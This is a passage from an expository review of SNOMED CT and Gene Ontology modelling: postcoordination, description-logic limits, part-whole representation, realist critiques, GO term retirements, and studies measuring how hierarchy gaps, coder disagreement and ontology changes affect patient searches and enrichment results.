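A good classifier should also let users create new concepts. Doctors could combine existing concepts as they wrote, and the classifier would put the result in the right place in the hierarchy. This is called postcoordination, and the expression given earlier for a father's heart attack is an example.

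Ohlsen, Hofer and Ingenerf (2025), in *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions*, counted 1,575 metals in the September 2024 edition but only 43 allergies to specific metals. To record an allergy to any other metal, such as a cobalt-chromium alloy, a user has to combine concepts.

Computers can handle the extra expressions. Karlsson and colleagues generated new expressions by replacing the site and morphology of existing findings with more specific ones. The ELK reasoner took 42 seconds to classify SNOMED CT plus a million of these, and about three and a half minutes with three million. Real expressions would be more varied, which could make them easier or harder to classify.

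Getting people to write good expressions is harder. Cornet and colleagues tried to record a condition that had no concept of its own, acute infective gastroenteritis caused by the Norwalk virus. They could start from the concept for gastroenteritis due to Norwalk-like viruses and add a sudden onset, or start from acute infective gastroenteritis and add the virus as the cause. A doctor would take the two expressions to mean the same thing.

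A classifier treated the two versions as different. The version with the added onset lacked the acute inflammation that is part of acute gastroenteritis. The version with the added virus was not classified as a kind of infective food poisoning, although SNOMED CT classed Norwalk gastroenteritis as one. Cornet and colleagues got the complete meaning only by joining the two starting concepts with "and", which they admit may be less intuitive.

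A form that offered users every permitted attribute would list as many as 16 for a finding and 23 for a procedure, most of them irrelevant to the case. SNOMED CT's rules were also too coarse to exclude many nonsensical combinations, such as a fractured lip. GALEN, an earlier European medical ontology, had fine-grained rules, but it needed about 280 general ones and about 23,000 specific ones, such as that fractures occur in bones. The freedom to combine concepts therefore creates more work for the people who write knowledge by hand.

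Postcoordination hasn't become routine. Ohlsen and colleagues write that in Germany, which has had a SNOMED CT licence since 2021, it is still "used hesitantly". They checked 136 distinct expressions from a company's medical history forms and found that 18 broke the rules. In half of those, an attribute had a value the rules didn't allow. They also checked 868 expressions for types of cancer, written for the January 2021 edition. By May 2024, 161 contained a retired concept, though they found a replacement for every one. Specialists had written these expressions at a desk, and a busy doctor would presumably make more mistakes. The check covers only form, so an expression can pass and still describe the wrong disease.

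Postcoordination also demands more of the software. With ready-made concepts, a hospital can look up ancestors in a precomputed table. SNOMED International's *Subsumption*, part of its technical guidance, says that comparing postcoordinated expressions takes description-logic techniques. As of 2025, Ohlsen and colleagues knew of only one terminology server for the main health data standard that supported postcoordination, and it was commercial. Large users have often taken the simpler route of adding their own concepts. Kaiser Permanente and the Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires each added tens of thousands.

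Combining terms has gone better in GO, where trained curators do it. The consortium retired 4,173 terms in about three years and added 768. Some of the retired terms were ready-made combinations, such as "histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus". Curators can now express these by linking simpler terms in a pathway model. They have standard training, a purpose-built editing program, and time to read the paper, none of which a doctor can count on during an appointment.

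### Whether a stronger logic would help

Some researchers think SNOMED CT gave up too much expressive power for speed. The terminologists Alan Rector and Sebastian Brandt argued that many of its difficulties would be easier to handle in a logic with "not" and "or". According to Hausam Consulting's *Still Searching for the Holy Grail of SNOMED CT Classification?*, they expected such a logic to let authors represent absence and context uniformly, handle parts and wholes better, and establish when a finding means the same as the result of a measurement.

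Absence is the clearest example of something EL cannot express. SNOMED CT had separate concepts for "closed fracture of skull" and "closed fracture of skull without intracranial injury", but their formal descriptions were identical. Bodenreider and colleagues doubted that this distinction belongs in an ontology, because it concerns what the doctor knows rather than the fracture itself. They still thought that some way to reason about "with" and "without" would be a valuable addition.

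Karlsson and colleagues warn that their reassuring results on postcoordination, which depend on EL, would no longer hold if the language gained new constructs. Fewer programs could then build the hierarchy, and the fastest ones would be among those ruled out.

One proposed compromise was to send the difficult axioms to a powerful program and everything else to a fast one. According to Hausam Consulting, this performed less well than hoped. A newer general-purpose program called Konclude looks more promising. In initial tests on a version of SNOMED CT with some uses of "not" and "only", it ran about as fast as the EL programs. The exponential results concern the worst inputs, and medical definitions may be much easier. But the test version used the new features only lightly, so the results don't show how well Konclude would perform once authors used them everywhere. More realistic tests were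 still to come.

EL++, the extended language that Baader and colleagues described in 2005, adds disjointness, transitive relations and some statements about numbers, and reasoning still takes only polynomial time. The statements about numbers are strictly limited. Every number is either "greater than 0" or "at most 0", so allowing authors to write both would reintroduce "or".

Adding a full "not" would help less than one might expect, because someone would still have to record the absence. Under the open-world assumption, a patient whose record doesn't mention a brain injury may still have one, so a classifier could not conclude that the patient had a fracture without a brain injury. Many of the gaps that Bodenreider and colleagues found could also be filled without a stronger logic. For example, an author could have distinguished bullous lichen planus from ordinary lichen planus with one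 more "some", by giving the bullous form a blister as its morphology.

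## The critics' view: categories and part-whole relations are badly modelled

A classifier works out the consequences of whatever authors have written, including their mistakes. Alan Rector had worked on GALEN and favoured using logic in medical terminologies. But in *Getting the foot out of the pelvis* (2011), Rector, Brandt and Schneider report that SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen.

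They wanted to use the hierarchy in two practical applications, so they checked whether it was good enough by examining the concepts in the Core Problem List Subset, which covers a large share of what doctors record. When a concept was in the wrong place, they traced the error to its source, corrected it, and reran the classifier to check that the error was gone and no other concept had moved.

Some faults were omissions, such as the missing link between heart attack and ischemic heart disease. Most were systematic, and some of these came from SNOMED CT's general method of representing anatomy. The foot's blood supply shows how such a fault can arise. The aorta divides in the abdomen into the iliac arteries, which run through the pelvis, and their branches continue down the leg. In simplified form, the mistake goes like this.

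1. An author treats the arteries of the foot as belonging to the iliac artery, because they branch from it further down.
2. Another author puts the iliac artery under "structure of pelvis", because it lies there.
3. The classifier concludes that an artery of the foot is a pelvic structure.
4. It therefore puts a cut artery in the foot under disorders of the pelvis.

A branch of an artery can leave the region where the artery lies, so "branch of" and "part of" need different treatment. Rector and colleagues listed branches among the areas of anatomy that needed rewriting from scratch.

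They concluded that the hierarchies "cannot be relied upon in their present state" for their applications, and they doubted that postcoordination would behave predictably. A search for pelvic injuries follows every level of the hierarchy, so it would return a patient with a cut foot, even if a doctor would never notice a mistake several levels above the concept on the screen.

The critics wanted SNOMED CT to keep using logic. They could find many of the root errors only with a classifier, and correcting one usually repairs similar errors elsewhere. The audit took less than three person-months with poorly integrated tools. They estimated that a small team with better tools could check the whole subset in under two years.

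Rector and colleagues called their study preliminary and looked only at concepts relevant to their applications. When an Australian health IT blog reprinted their conclusions, a reader replied that the maintainers had already logged the heart attack problem. The reader added that other terminologies had similar errors, and that SNOMED CT's logic at least made them detectable. The blogger asked why nobody had fixed the errors. Another reader answered that the members had to agree on each solution, and that perhaps ten people in the world had the necessary skills.

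The heart attack link is now in place, and some researchers do rely on the hierarchy. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* recommends using the hierarchy to define which patients to include in a study. One of its caveats is that a researcher may not want every subtype SNOMED CT supplies, such as gestational diabetes in a study of diabetes.

Rector and colleagues also complained of "helter-skelter modelling", in which authors described similar things in different ways. López-García and Schulz later counted 852 patterns in how authors built definitions, 92% of them in clinical findings and procedures. Some variety is reasonable, since an operation needs different attributes from a scan. But López-García and Schulz cite research showing that parts of an ontology with no explicit pattern tend to contain more defects.

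### Three concepts for each body part

Anatomy is difficult to model in SNOMED CT because doctors usually, but not always, treat a problem with a part as a problem with the whole. For example, repairing a heart valve is a heart operation. Amputating a finger is an operation on the hand but not an amputation of the hand. Doctors make this distinction without thinking, but modellers have to write it into the terminology.

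Basic EL can't express the rule that a part of a part is a part of the whole. SNOMED CT gets round this with SEP triplets, which represent a body part by three concepts (structure, entire and part). For the hand, they are:

- Entire hand, which means a whole hand.
- Hand part, which means anything that is part of a hand but less than a whole one, such as a finger.
- Hand structure, which means either of these.

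Authors then connect the triplets with is-a relations. Baader and colleagues use the example of the finger, the hand and the upper limb:

Entire finger ⊑ Finger structure ⊑ Hand part ⊑ Hand structure ⊑ Upper limb part ⊑ Upper limb structure

Each of these is a true is-a relation because of what the concepts mean. A finger is a kind of hand part, though not a kind of hand. The classifier can follow the chain without any rules about parts and wholes.

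Authors should use the structure concepts to define an injury, so that the classifier correctly treats an injury to a finger structure as an injury to a hand structure and to an upper limb structure. They should use the entire concepts to define an amputation. An entire finger is not an entire hand, so the classifier does not treat the amputation of a finger as the amputation of a hand.

Suppose an author makes one wrong choice and defines amputation of the upper limb with "upper limb structure":

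Amputation of upper limb ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃location.Upper limb structure

Amputation of a finger has the location "entire finger". By the chain above, an entire finger is an upper limb structure. The classifier therefore concludes that amputation of a finger is an amputation of the upper limb, and a hospital that searches for patients who have lost an arm will also find patients who have lost only a finger. Amputations of the hand and the thumb are misclassified in the same way. An editor who inspected the definition of finger amputation would find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake is in the definition of upper limb amputation.

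Ambiguous names made this mistake easier to make. *SNOMED reaching its adolescence* (Schulz, Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues, 2008) found that SNOMED CT used "kidney" as a name for both the entire kidney and the kidney structure. Many triplets were also incomplete.

Editors sometimes departed from the scheme deliberately. SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model*, a guide for training authors, gives the example of the tissue around the kidney. This tissue isn't part of the kidney, but editors classed it as a kidney structure so that an abscess there would count as a renal abscess, which is how doctors think of it. SNOMED International admits that this practice made the terminology arbitrary in places, and plans to name such areas explicitly, as in "structure of kidney and perirenal tissue".

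The triplets also helped when SNOMED RT merged with Clinical Terms Version 3, because the merged terminology could keep both sets of codes. Where the two had a concept with the same name, the SNOMED RT code became the structure concept and the Clinical Terms Version 3 code became the entire concept. Editors still find unmatched pairs.

### The proposed replacement

Baader and colleagues wanted to state the part-whole relations directly, using EL++, the extended language from 2005. An author would write that a finger is a proper part of a hand (a part that is less than the whole), and that a hand is a proper part of an upper limb. There would be two relations for location:

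has-location ∘ proper-part-of ⊑ has-location

has-exact-location ⊑ has-location

The first line means that something located in a part is also located in the whole. The second means that an exact location is also a location. No rule extends an exact location from the part to the whole. Authors would define injuries with "has-location", so an injury to a finger would also be an injury to the hand. They would define amputations with "has-exact-location", so an amputation of a finger would not be an amputation of the hand.

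This removes two extra concepts for each body part, and in experiments it also made classification faster. But thousands of existing definitions refer to the extra concepts, so Baader and colleagues tried to define those concepts in the new language. They defined "hand part" as any proper part of a hand, and "hand structure" as a hand or any part of one.

A finger, or any piece of one, is always less than a whole hand, so "finger structure" belongs under "hand part", but the classifier could infer from the new definitions only that it belongs under "hand structure". Baader and colleagues could restore the missing relation with another rule, but the rule created a circular dependency that OWL 2, the standard language for ontologies on the web, does not allow. Although their own classifier accepted the rule, programs that followed the standard would have rejected the whole ontology.

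Not all critics of SNOMED CT wanted to get rid of the triplets. Seyed, Rector and colleagues, in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*, compared the triplets with four alternatives. Users complained that triplets were cumbersome to browse, but Seyed and colleagues thought better labels could solve this. The alternative that kept the triplets and defined them using "or" was the slowest with every classifier in preliminary tests. Seyed and colleagues did see an advantage in stating part-whole relations explicitly. For example, an author could then state that if a body part is on the left, whatever it belongs to is also on the left, provided the larger structure has a side.

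"Part of" needs a careful definition. In the American Medical Informatics Association's *KR-MED 2004 Proceedings*, Thomas Bittner distinguishes being a component of something from being contained in it. The stomach is a component of the digestive system, while the brain is contained in the skull. In its guide, SNOMED International similarly treats a kidney as part of a woman's body, but an embryo or an artificial implant as only located there. The upper arm bone is not part of the shoulder region, because the bone's lower end is outside that region.

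### What SNOMED International has changed

SNOMED International has kept the triplets and revised much of the anatomy around them. *What is the abdomen?* describes a review of the trunk that began with the January 2019 release. The word "abdomen" had at least seven meanings. The international list of anatomical terms excluded the pelvis from the abdomen, while the Foundational Model of Anatomy, a large anatomical ontology, included it. The editors created separate concepts for the abdomen with and without the pelvis, and gave each a text definition.

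They also applied the rule that one structure can go under another only if the first lies entirely inside the second. This would have prevented the foot from being classified under the pelvis. By the same rule, the arch of the aorta is a structure of the chest, but the whole aorta is not, because it continues into the abdomen.

After the editors released their first changes, an imaging expert told them that the new anatomy did not suit MRI and CT scans. For a radiologist, "abdomen" can mean a full slice through the body, including the back, so the editors added another set of concepts for cross-sections. Philosophers could not have settled in advance which meaning of "abdomen" was right, because different specialists need different meanings and the terminology has to have a separate concept for each.

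The revision also covers the ankle. In a copy of SNOMED CT listed by HL7 (2024), the standards body for health data, the ankle's old link to "lower extremity part" is inactive, and the ankle now has the parent "structure of ankle and/or foot". SNOMED International says in *Anatomical Structure Modeling* that it will eventually retire "combined site" concepts, because users can't tell whether such a concept means all of the sites or any part of them.

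It is less clear how far SNOMED International has replaced the underlying model. The definitions in *What is the abdomen?* state part-whole relations explicitly. A liver structure, for example, is anything that is all or part of an entire liver. But SNOMED International says in its guide, which follows the January 2026 rules, that the part-of relations it distributes do not affect the classifier and need much more work. Perhaps editors use the newer relations to build the hierarchy and distribute only the result, or perhaps that passage of the guide is out of date.

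### What a concept stands for

The philosopher Barry Smith, the physician Werner Ceusters and other realists make a more basic criticism. In their view, an ontology should represent the kinds of thing that exist, such as organs and diseases, whether or not any doctor knows about them. They object to the word "concept" because it can refer to a thing, to somebody's idea of the thing, or to the meaning of a word.

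An is-a relation says that every A is a B, which is a claim about individual As, so whoever writes one needs to know what an individual A is. Schulz and colleagues ask whether an instance of SNOMED CT's "chest pain" is the pain in the patient's chest or the entry in the medical record. If three doctors record the same pain, there is one instance on the first reading and three on the second. They argue that the conclusions a computer draws from SNOMED CT will be unreliable until its editors choose one reading.

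Héja, Surján and Varga (2008), in *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, looked for confusions of this sort while evaluating the terminology for use in Hungary. They compared it with DOLCE, an ontology of very general categories such as physical objects and events. In SNOMED CT, "smoker", which is a person, was under a finding about smoking behaviour. "Alcoholic beverage" was under "ethyl alcohol", although such a drink only contains alcohol. Haemin was under haemoglobin, although it is only a constituent of haemoglobin.

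Héja and colleagues chose concepts that they expected to be wrong, so their examples don't show how common such errors are. They also concede that these errors are a minor problem for a doctor who only wants to find the right code. Such a doctor may well find it helpful that beer is listed near alcohol. They object because a program would apply the hierarchy literally.

The realists' case is strongest for concepts that describe what somebody knows. Schulz and colleagues cite "newly diagnosed diabetes" and "neoplasm, uncertain whether benign or malignant". Diabetes is the same disease whether or not it was just diagnosed, and a tumour is benign, malignant or somewhere in between before a pathologist examines it.

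Cimino had based his requirements for medical vocabularies on concepts, and in 2006 he defended this approach against Smith. He argued that a terminology should represent both the kinds of things that exist in the world and the concepts that clinicians use. This is useful in practice because doctors often have to treat a suspected heart attack before the test results arrive. If the record could contain only confirmed heart attacks, a colleague reading it the next day would not know why the patient was treated. The record should preserve the doctor's suspicion, even if it turns out to be wrong.

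So doctors have to be able to record a suspected or absent condition, but it is hard to do this in EL. SNOMED CT has a separate hierarchy for findings and procedures in a special context, including family history. A simplified definition might be:

Suspected heart attack ≡ Situation ⊓ ∃associated finding.Heart attack ⊓ ∃finding context.Suspected

Taken literally, "∃associated finding.Heart attack" means that there is a heart attack. Schulz and colleagues point out the same problem with "biopsy planned", whose definition implies that a biopsy exists, even if the patient later cancels it. This may do little harm in practice, because the classifier doesn't put the suspected heart attack under "heart attack", so a search for heart attacks won't return it.

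Absence causes more trouble. Suppose an author defines two more concepts in the same way:

No heart attack ≡ Situation ⊓ ∃associated finding.Heart attack ⊓ ∃finding context.Absent

No heart disease ≡ Situation ⊓ ∃associated finding.Heart disease ⊓ ∃finding context.Absent

A heart attack is a heart disease, so the classifier puts "no heart attack" under "no heart disease", which is backwards. A search for people without heart disease would then include a patient who has not had a heart attack but has a faulty valve. Cimino's defence doesn't help here, because no clinician uses "no heart attack" to mean "no heart disease" either. The realists seem to be right that such statements do not belong in the same logical hierarchy as diseases, and Cimino is right that doctors need somewhere to record them.

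### Separating the dictionary, the ontology and the record

Schulz and colleagues proposed a way to satisfy both requirements. They wanted to divide SNOMED CT into components with different jobs.

- The ontology would describe kinds of thing, such as heart attacks and biopsies, in EL++. It would state exactly what the instances of each kind are.
- The dictionary would contain the words that clinicians use in each language, with links to the ontology.
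- The information model would describe the structure of the record, including whether a finding is suspected, absent or planned.

A doctor would then record "heart attack" from the ontology and "suspected" in a separate field. Reasoning about uncertainty would happen outside EL, which was not designed for it. Schulz and colleagues expected the cost of the whole programme, including better definitions and clearer top-level categories, to be considerable.

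Storing a qualifier such as "suspected" separately from the diagnosis code creates a danger of its own. If a hospital sends the code for "heart attack" to a second hospital whose software ignores the field containing "suspected", the patient's record there will show a confirmed heart attack. A single code for "suspected heart attack" prevents this error because the two parts can't be separated. Record systems also differ in what they store separately. One may put the site of a pain in its own field, while another uses a single code for "foot pain". SNOMED International's *terminology information model boundary issues* presents SNOMED CT's logic as a way to work out when two such records mean the same thing.

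SNOMED International has accepted the principle in some cases. Its *Body parts and regions* rules out new concepts for the male or female breast, because the patient's sex belongs in the information model. But the organisation has not moved all suspicions, absences and plans out of the terminology.

### What counts as a biological process

Smith and his colleagues also criticised the Gene Ontology in the early 2000s. They objected, among other things, to its use of "part of", which GO's documentation at the time explained as "can be part of". A replication fork, the place where a cell is copying its DNA, was part of the nucleus in this sense, although it is there only during copying. A program can infer little from "can be", because if A can be part of B and B can be part of C, it doesn't follow that A is ever part of C.

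In 2005 Smith, Ceusters and several other researchers, including members of the GO team, published stricter definitions of relations such as "part of". Under these, "A is part of B" means that every A is part of some B. The criticism therefore improved GO fairly directly.

The dispute over biological processes has lasted longer. GO distinguishes a molecular function from the larger process it serves, but any chemical reaction in a cell also happens over time, and for years GO's curators treated many single reactions as processes. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* describes how the consortium narrowed "metabolic process" to pathways that build molecules or break them down. GO now classifies the conversion of one molecule into another only as a function.

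For example, some enzymes attach methyl groups to DNA. GO had a process term for the attachment and a function term for the enzyme's activity, and both described the same event. The consortium retired the process term and moved many of the genes annotated with it to a more informative term for what the methylation achieves. Methylation helps pack a stretch of DNA so tightly that the genes there stay switched off.

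This was part of the revision that added 768 terms and removed 4,173 between November 2022 and July 2025. Some terms were removed because curators can now build them in pathway models, and the consortium gives these other common reasons for removal.

| Reason | Example | What was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The term describes the result of disturbing a cell | Negative regulation of necrotic cell death | More cells may die when a gene is missing, but preventing their death need not be the gene's job |
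| The "process" is really a function | Histone H2A acetylation | It is one chemical change, which an enzyme's activity already covers |
| The term describes a step within a reaction | Formation of a persulfide by sulphur transfer from free cysteine | The reaction as a whole is the useful unit |
| The substrate is not realistic | One form of 4,4′-diapophytoene desaturase | Known enzymes do not act on the substrate, or it does not matter in living cells |

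GO lost about 13% of its molecular function terms and 9% of its process terms, but only 2% of its terms for cellular components. Biologists seem to agree more easily on where something is in a cell than on what it does there. More than 1,000 of the removed terms described enzyme activities. Editors dropped them as redundant or too specific while matching that part of GO to two outside catalogues of reactions. The ontology has continued to shrink, and by June 2026 it had about 1,600 fewer terms than in July 2025.

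A critic could call this an admission that the first modelling had failed. GO had separated functions from processes since 2000, so nobody needed new experiments to see that histone H2A acetylation was in the wrong category. The duplicates also harmed users, who often complained that an enrichment analysis gave them a long list of nearly identical terms, from which a biologist had to pick out the ones that mattered.

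But some of the removed terms, such as the ready-made combinations that pathway models replaced, were reasonable when curators added them. The consortium does not report how many terms it removed for each reason, so the share that were mistakes from the start is unknown. Much of the earlier work survived because curators transferred annotations to other terms where they could.

GO's upkeep caused part of the problem, though. GO grew from the bottom up. When curators reading a paper could not find a suitable term, they asked for a new one. Each request made sense on its own, but together thousands of them produced overlapping terms. The whole hierarchy needs review from time to time, and for about two decades GO got little of it. The consortium has put more of its effort into reviewing whole branches from the top down, with specialists in each field, only in the last five years or so.

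## How common the errors are and what they do to results

Curators and critics agree that SNOMED CT and GO contain errors. The curators expect to correct them gradually, while the critics doubt that anyone can rely on the hierarchies in the meantime. Both positions depend on how many errors there are and how they affect results, and researchers know more about the effects than about the number.

### What editors record when they retire a concept

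SNOMED CT keeps its retired concepts, usually with a reason. Lee and colleagues counted the reasons in the December 2025 edition.

| Reason for retirement | Concepts |
| --- | --- |
| Duplicate of another concept | 38,888 |
| Ambiguous | 32,800 |
| Moved elsewhere | 22,433 |
| Does not follow current editorial policy | 15,807 |
| Limited | 12,869 |
| Outdated | 9,041 |
| Derived from a classification | 9,011 |
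| Erroneous | 2,545 |
| Meaning unknown | 415 |

SNOMED CT has about 144,000 retired concepts, or nearly four for every ten still in use. Editors marked only 2% of the retired concepts as erroneous, meaning that they contain a technical error. The 2% leaves out other mistakes, such as duplicates, so it can't be used as an error rate for SNOMED CT. A hospital that searches for one copy of a duplicated concept may miss the patients recorded under the other. Outdated concepts are also retired, but they may have been good when they were written.

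The counts have also built up over many years, and they cover only the faults that somebody found. A high number could mean that the content was poor or that the editors were thorough. More importantly, the counts leave out the errors that worry the critics most. Editors usually fix inconsistencies by revising a concept rather than retiring it. They don't record reasons for removing relationships, and they can't retire an is-a relation that is missing.

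An audit can look for these problems directly, but its result depends on what the auditor counts as a problem. Lee and colleagues examined 58 concepts for CT scans in Canada's extension of SNOMED CT and found at least one potential problem in 38 of them. None of the problems was a false statement, and many were names with a word missing. Twenty-eight concepts broke the editorial rules, for example because an author had marked them as primitive although their attributes defined them fully. When the three researchers independently classified ten of the problems, they initially agreed on only six.

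A team at the University of Texas wrote a program that compared concept names and listed 3,228 is-a relations that seemed to be missing from the March 2022 release. A physician checked a random 100 and confirmed 89. If the rest were similar, about 2,900 relations were missing, or one for every 130 concepts. This estimate is rough, and the true number is probably higher, since the program could only detect missing relations by comparing names.

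### A search that missed 93% of its patients

The same team then measured how such gaps affect searches of medical records. In *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2024) used the records of about 7 million Americans who had been tested for COVID-19 or diagnosed with it or another acute respiratory illness. The records came from more than 700 hospitals and 7,000 clinics and contained 567 million diagnosis entries. Many entries used the codes of the American billing system, so the researchers first translated them into SNOMED CT.

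They tested 407 missing and 48 wrong is-a relations, one at a time. Suppose that concept A should be under concept B but isn't. A search for B will miss every patient whose record has only A or something below it. Recall is the share of the right patients that the search finds:

recall = patients found under B ÷ patients found under A or B

In the September 2023 US edition of SNOMED CT, "osteoarthritis of knee" was not under "arthritis of knee". A search for arthritis of the knee found 47,552 patients, but would have found 660,907 with the missing relation in place. Its recall was about 7%, so a researcher who used it to study knee arthritis would have missed more than 613,000 patients.

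Hao and colleagues also averaged recall over "arthritis of knee" and all the broader concepts above it. These figures were much higher, with a macro-average of 87% and a micro-average of 97%. Some invented numbers, in thousands of patients, show how one missing relation can produce such different results.

| Search | Patients found | Patients it should find | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arthritis of the knee | 50 | 650 | 8% |
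| Arthritis | 1,500 | 1,500 | 100% |
| Joint disorder | 3,000 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Disease | 7,000 | 7,000 | 100% |

The broader searches miss no patients, because osteoarthritis of the knee is also a kind of osteoarthritis, which comes under "arthritis". The macro-average gives each search equal weight, so it is (8 + 100 + 100 + 100) ÷ 4, or 77%. The micro-average adds up the patients across all four searches before dividing, so it is 11,550 ÷ 12,150, or 95%. More than half of the patients counted in it come from the search for "disease".

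All of these figures are correct. The averages describe how much damage a missing relation does across the hierarchy, which could help SNOMED CT's editors decide what to repair first. Someone looking for patients with knee arthritis runs only the first search, which has a recall of 7%.

Hao and colleagues list ten of the missing relations in detail. In seven of them, a search for the concept that should have been the parent missed more than a third of the patients it should have found. For example, a search for arthritis of the spine found 21% of them. In the other three, the search missed less than 0.3%. "Inflammatory carcinoma of breast" was not listed under "inflammatory disorder of breast", but the search missed only 34 of 60,272 patients. The size of the loss depends on how many patients have the misplaced condition and whether their records also contain another concept that the search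 covers.

Wrong relations instead add patients who don't belong in the search results. "Toxic encephalopathy" is brain damage from a poison, and SNOMED CT wrongly put it under "toxic metabolic encephalopathy". A search for the broader term found 192,904 patients, of whom 79% belonged in the results. Sixteen of the 48 wrong relations had no measurable effect, because no patient in the records had either condition.

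In the worst case, "finding of thought content" was misplaced under "disturbance in content of thought", and by the researchers' count only 8 of the 212,681 patients found had such a disturbance. But the researchers counted every patient below the misplaced concept as a mistake. Many of these patients may have belonged in the results, because some findings of thought content, such as delusions, are disturbances.

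The study reports that both kinds of error had a statistically significant effect. This means less than it seems to, because a missing relation can only lower recall or leave it at 100%, so a test of whether typical recall is below 100% will almost always be significant. The researchers got the same result when they removed 400 relations at random.

How the defects were selected matters more, because it means the sample can't show how common missing relations are or how much damage a typical one does. The 407 missing relations came from six earlier studies, in which programs suggested candidates, mostly by comparing names, and experts checked a sample. Comparing names makes it easy to match "osteoarthritis of knee" with "arthritis of knee", but would probably have missed that a heart attack belongs under ischemic heart disease.

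The six studies confirmed 812 missing relations in SNOMED CT releases from 2015 to 2022, and by September 2023 SNOMED CT contained 368 of them. SNOMED International reworked its osteoarthritis concepts in May 2026, so the knee relation may now be there too.

Many searches work well. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* compared searches that used one concept and everything below it with older lists of codes that researchers had chosen for 276 diseases. A single concept could represent 257 of the diseases. The F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of the patients found who belong there), measured how closely the results matched, with 1 being a perfect match. The two methods selected exactly the same patients for 29 diseases, and the score was above 0.9 for 135, so a single concept was a good substitute for the older list about half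 the time. Some of the mismatches may be differences of definition and not errors in SNOMED CT, since the older lists were not perfect either.

### Whether two people choose the same concept

A search can also fail because two doctors recorded the same condition under different concepts. Correcting the hierarchy helps only if both concepts end up under the concept the search uses.

In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025) had two rheumatologists code diagnoses from the outpatient letters of an English hospital. Both rheumatologists, working separately, coded 291 of the diagnosis lines, and they chose exactly the same concepts 73% of the time. They agreed exactly on 82% of the lines that contained one diagnosis and 8% of those that contained several.

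Many of the disagreements were small. In 95% of cases the two choices were within three is-a steps of each other on average. A panel of clinicians judged 98% of the doctors' choices good or at least acceptable, though the panel included the two doctors themselves. Distance in the hierarchy was only a rough guide to how bad a choice was. One doctor coded "mild colitis" as "disorder of colon", one step from the right answer, but the panel rejected it as far too vague. Commercial software coding the same lines matched the panel's answer in 62% of cases, compared with 78% for the doctors.

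Agreement was lower in several other studies. *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making* reports that two reviewers chose the same concept for 130 of 189 items (69%). In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018) divided 20 short medical texts into 231 phrases. Two experts prepared a reference answer for each phrase, and both annotators matched it exactly for only 50 phrases (22%). The annotators were doctors or final-year medical students, and the study didn't require them to have experience with SNOMED CT.

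Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to the annotators. They counted 156 that involved carelessness or a lack of knowledge, and only 22 that involved the ontology. For example, an annotator read "MVT qd" as a daily multivitamin when it meant three cancer drugs, a mistake that no improvement to SNOMED CT's hierarchy would have prevented.

*Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts* (Andrews, Richesson and Krischer, 2007) compared the SNOMED CT codes that three companies selling coding services assigned to 319 questions and answers from medical research forms. It found no significant agreement between the companies, even with a very generous definition of agreement.

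When coders choose different codes, a program can sometimes work out that the two expressions are equivalent. Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts*, tried this on codes that didn't match, but the data were still not acceptably comparable. They concluded that coders needed clearer and perhaps simpler rules.

Rules and practice do seem to help annotators agree. For a competition between coding programs, SNOMED International recruited six annotators with clinical backgrounds, gave them a written policy and held weekly meetings to discuss problems. Davidson, Hardman and colleagues (2025), in *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge*, measured their agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. If two annotators each record five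 concepts and four are the same, there are six distinct concepts, and the index is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The six annotators averaged 0.85.

Concepts that mean nearly the same thing still caused trouble. When a doctor wrote that a patient was "stable", an annotator could choose "patient's condition stable", "patient condition unchanged" or "symptom not changed". None of the three winning programs ever found "symptom not changed". Davidson and colleagues thought several of these concepts were interchangeable. Here SNOMED CT is partly responsible, because it offers a choice that neither doctors nor programs can make consistently.

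### How a missing annotation hides a result

In GO, errors and gaps matter most for their effect on enrichment analysis. If K of N genes are annotated with a certain GO term and an experiment produces a list of n genes, the list would contain about n × K ÷ N annotated genes by chance alone. In the earlier tumour example, this was 200 × 200 ÷ 20,000, or two.

The probability of finding at least k annotated genes by chance is:

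P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) ÷ C(N, n), summed over every i from k upwards

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A smaller probability is stronger evidence. The software has to be strict because it tests so many terms. At a 5% threshold, 10,000 irrelevant terms would produce about 500 false results.

An influenza study shows how much the answer depends on K. Biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing interferon-gamma, a protein that switches on other genes. *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018) uses a list of 967 genes whose activity changes during influenza, so "response to interferon-gamma" should have been among the results.

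GO had no such term until March 2008. Up to 2011, only 15 human genes were annotated with it, and two of them were on the list. If humans have 20,000 genes, we would expect 0.7 of the 15 to be on the list by chance. The probability of finding two or more by chance is about 16%, which is too high to support a conclusion.

By 2012, 87 genes had the annotation. If the same proportion were on the list, that would be about 12 genes, and the probability of finding so many by chance is only about 0.1%. The list of genes stayed the same, but the term did become significant in 2012, probably because the 2009 pandemic had led to more research on influenza. Before 2012, a laboratory with good data could have concluded that its experiment had found nothing.

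### How far the conclusions change between releases

Tomczak and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis for gene lists from 104 studies of disease, using the GO release from each year between 2004 and 2015, and compared the results with those from March 2015, again using the Jaccard index. When they changed only the annotations, the typical index was no higher than 0.1 for any year up to 2010. When they changed only the ontology, it rose steadily from 0.27 for 2004. Most of the difference therefore came from the annotations.

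The number of significant terms also grew. The influenza list had four with the 2004 release and 112 with the 2015 release, and a list for pancreatic cancer went from none to 81. For the two cancers that the researchers examined closely, individual terms often became significant and later stopped being so.

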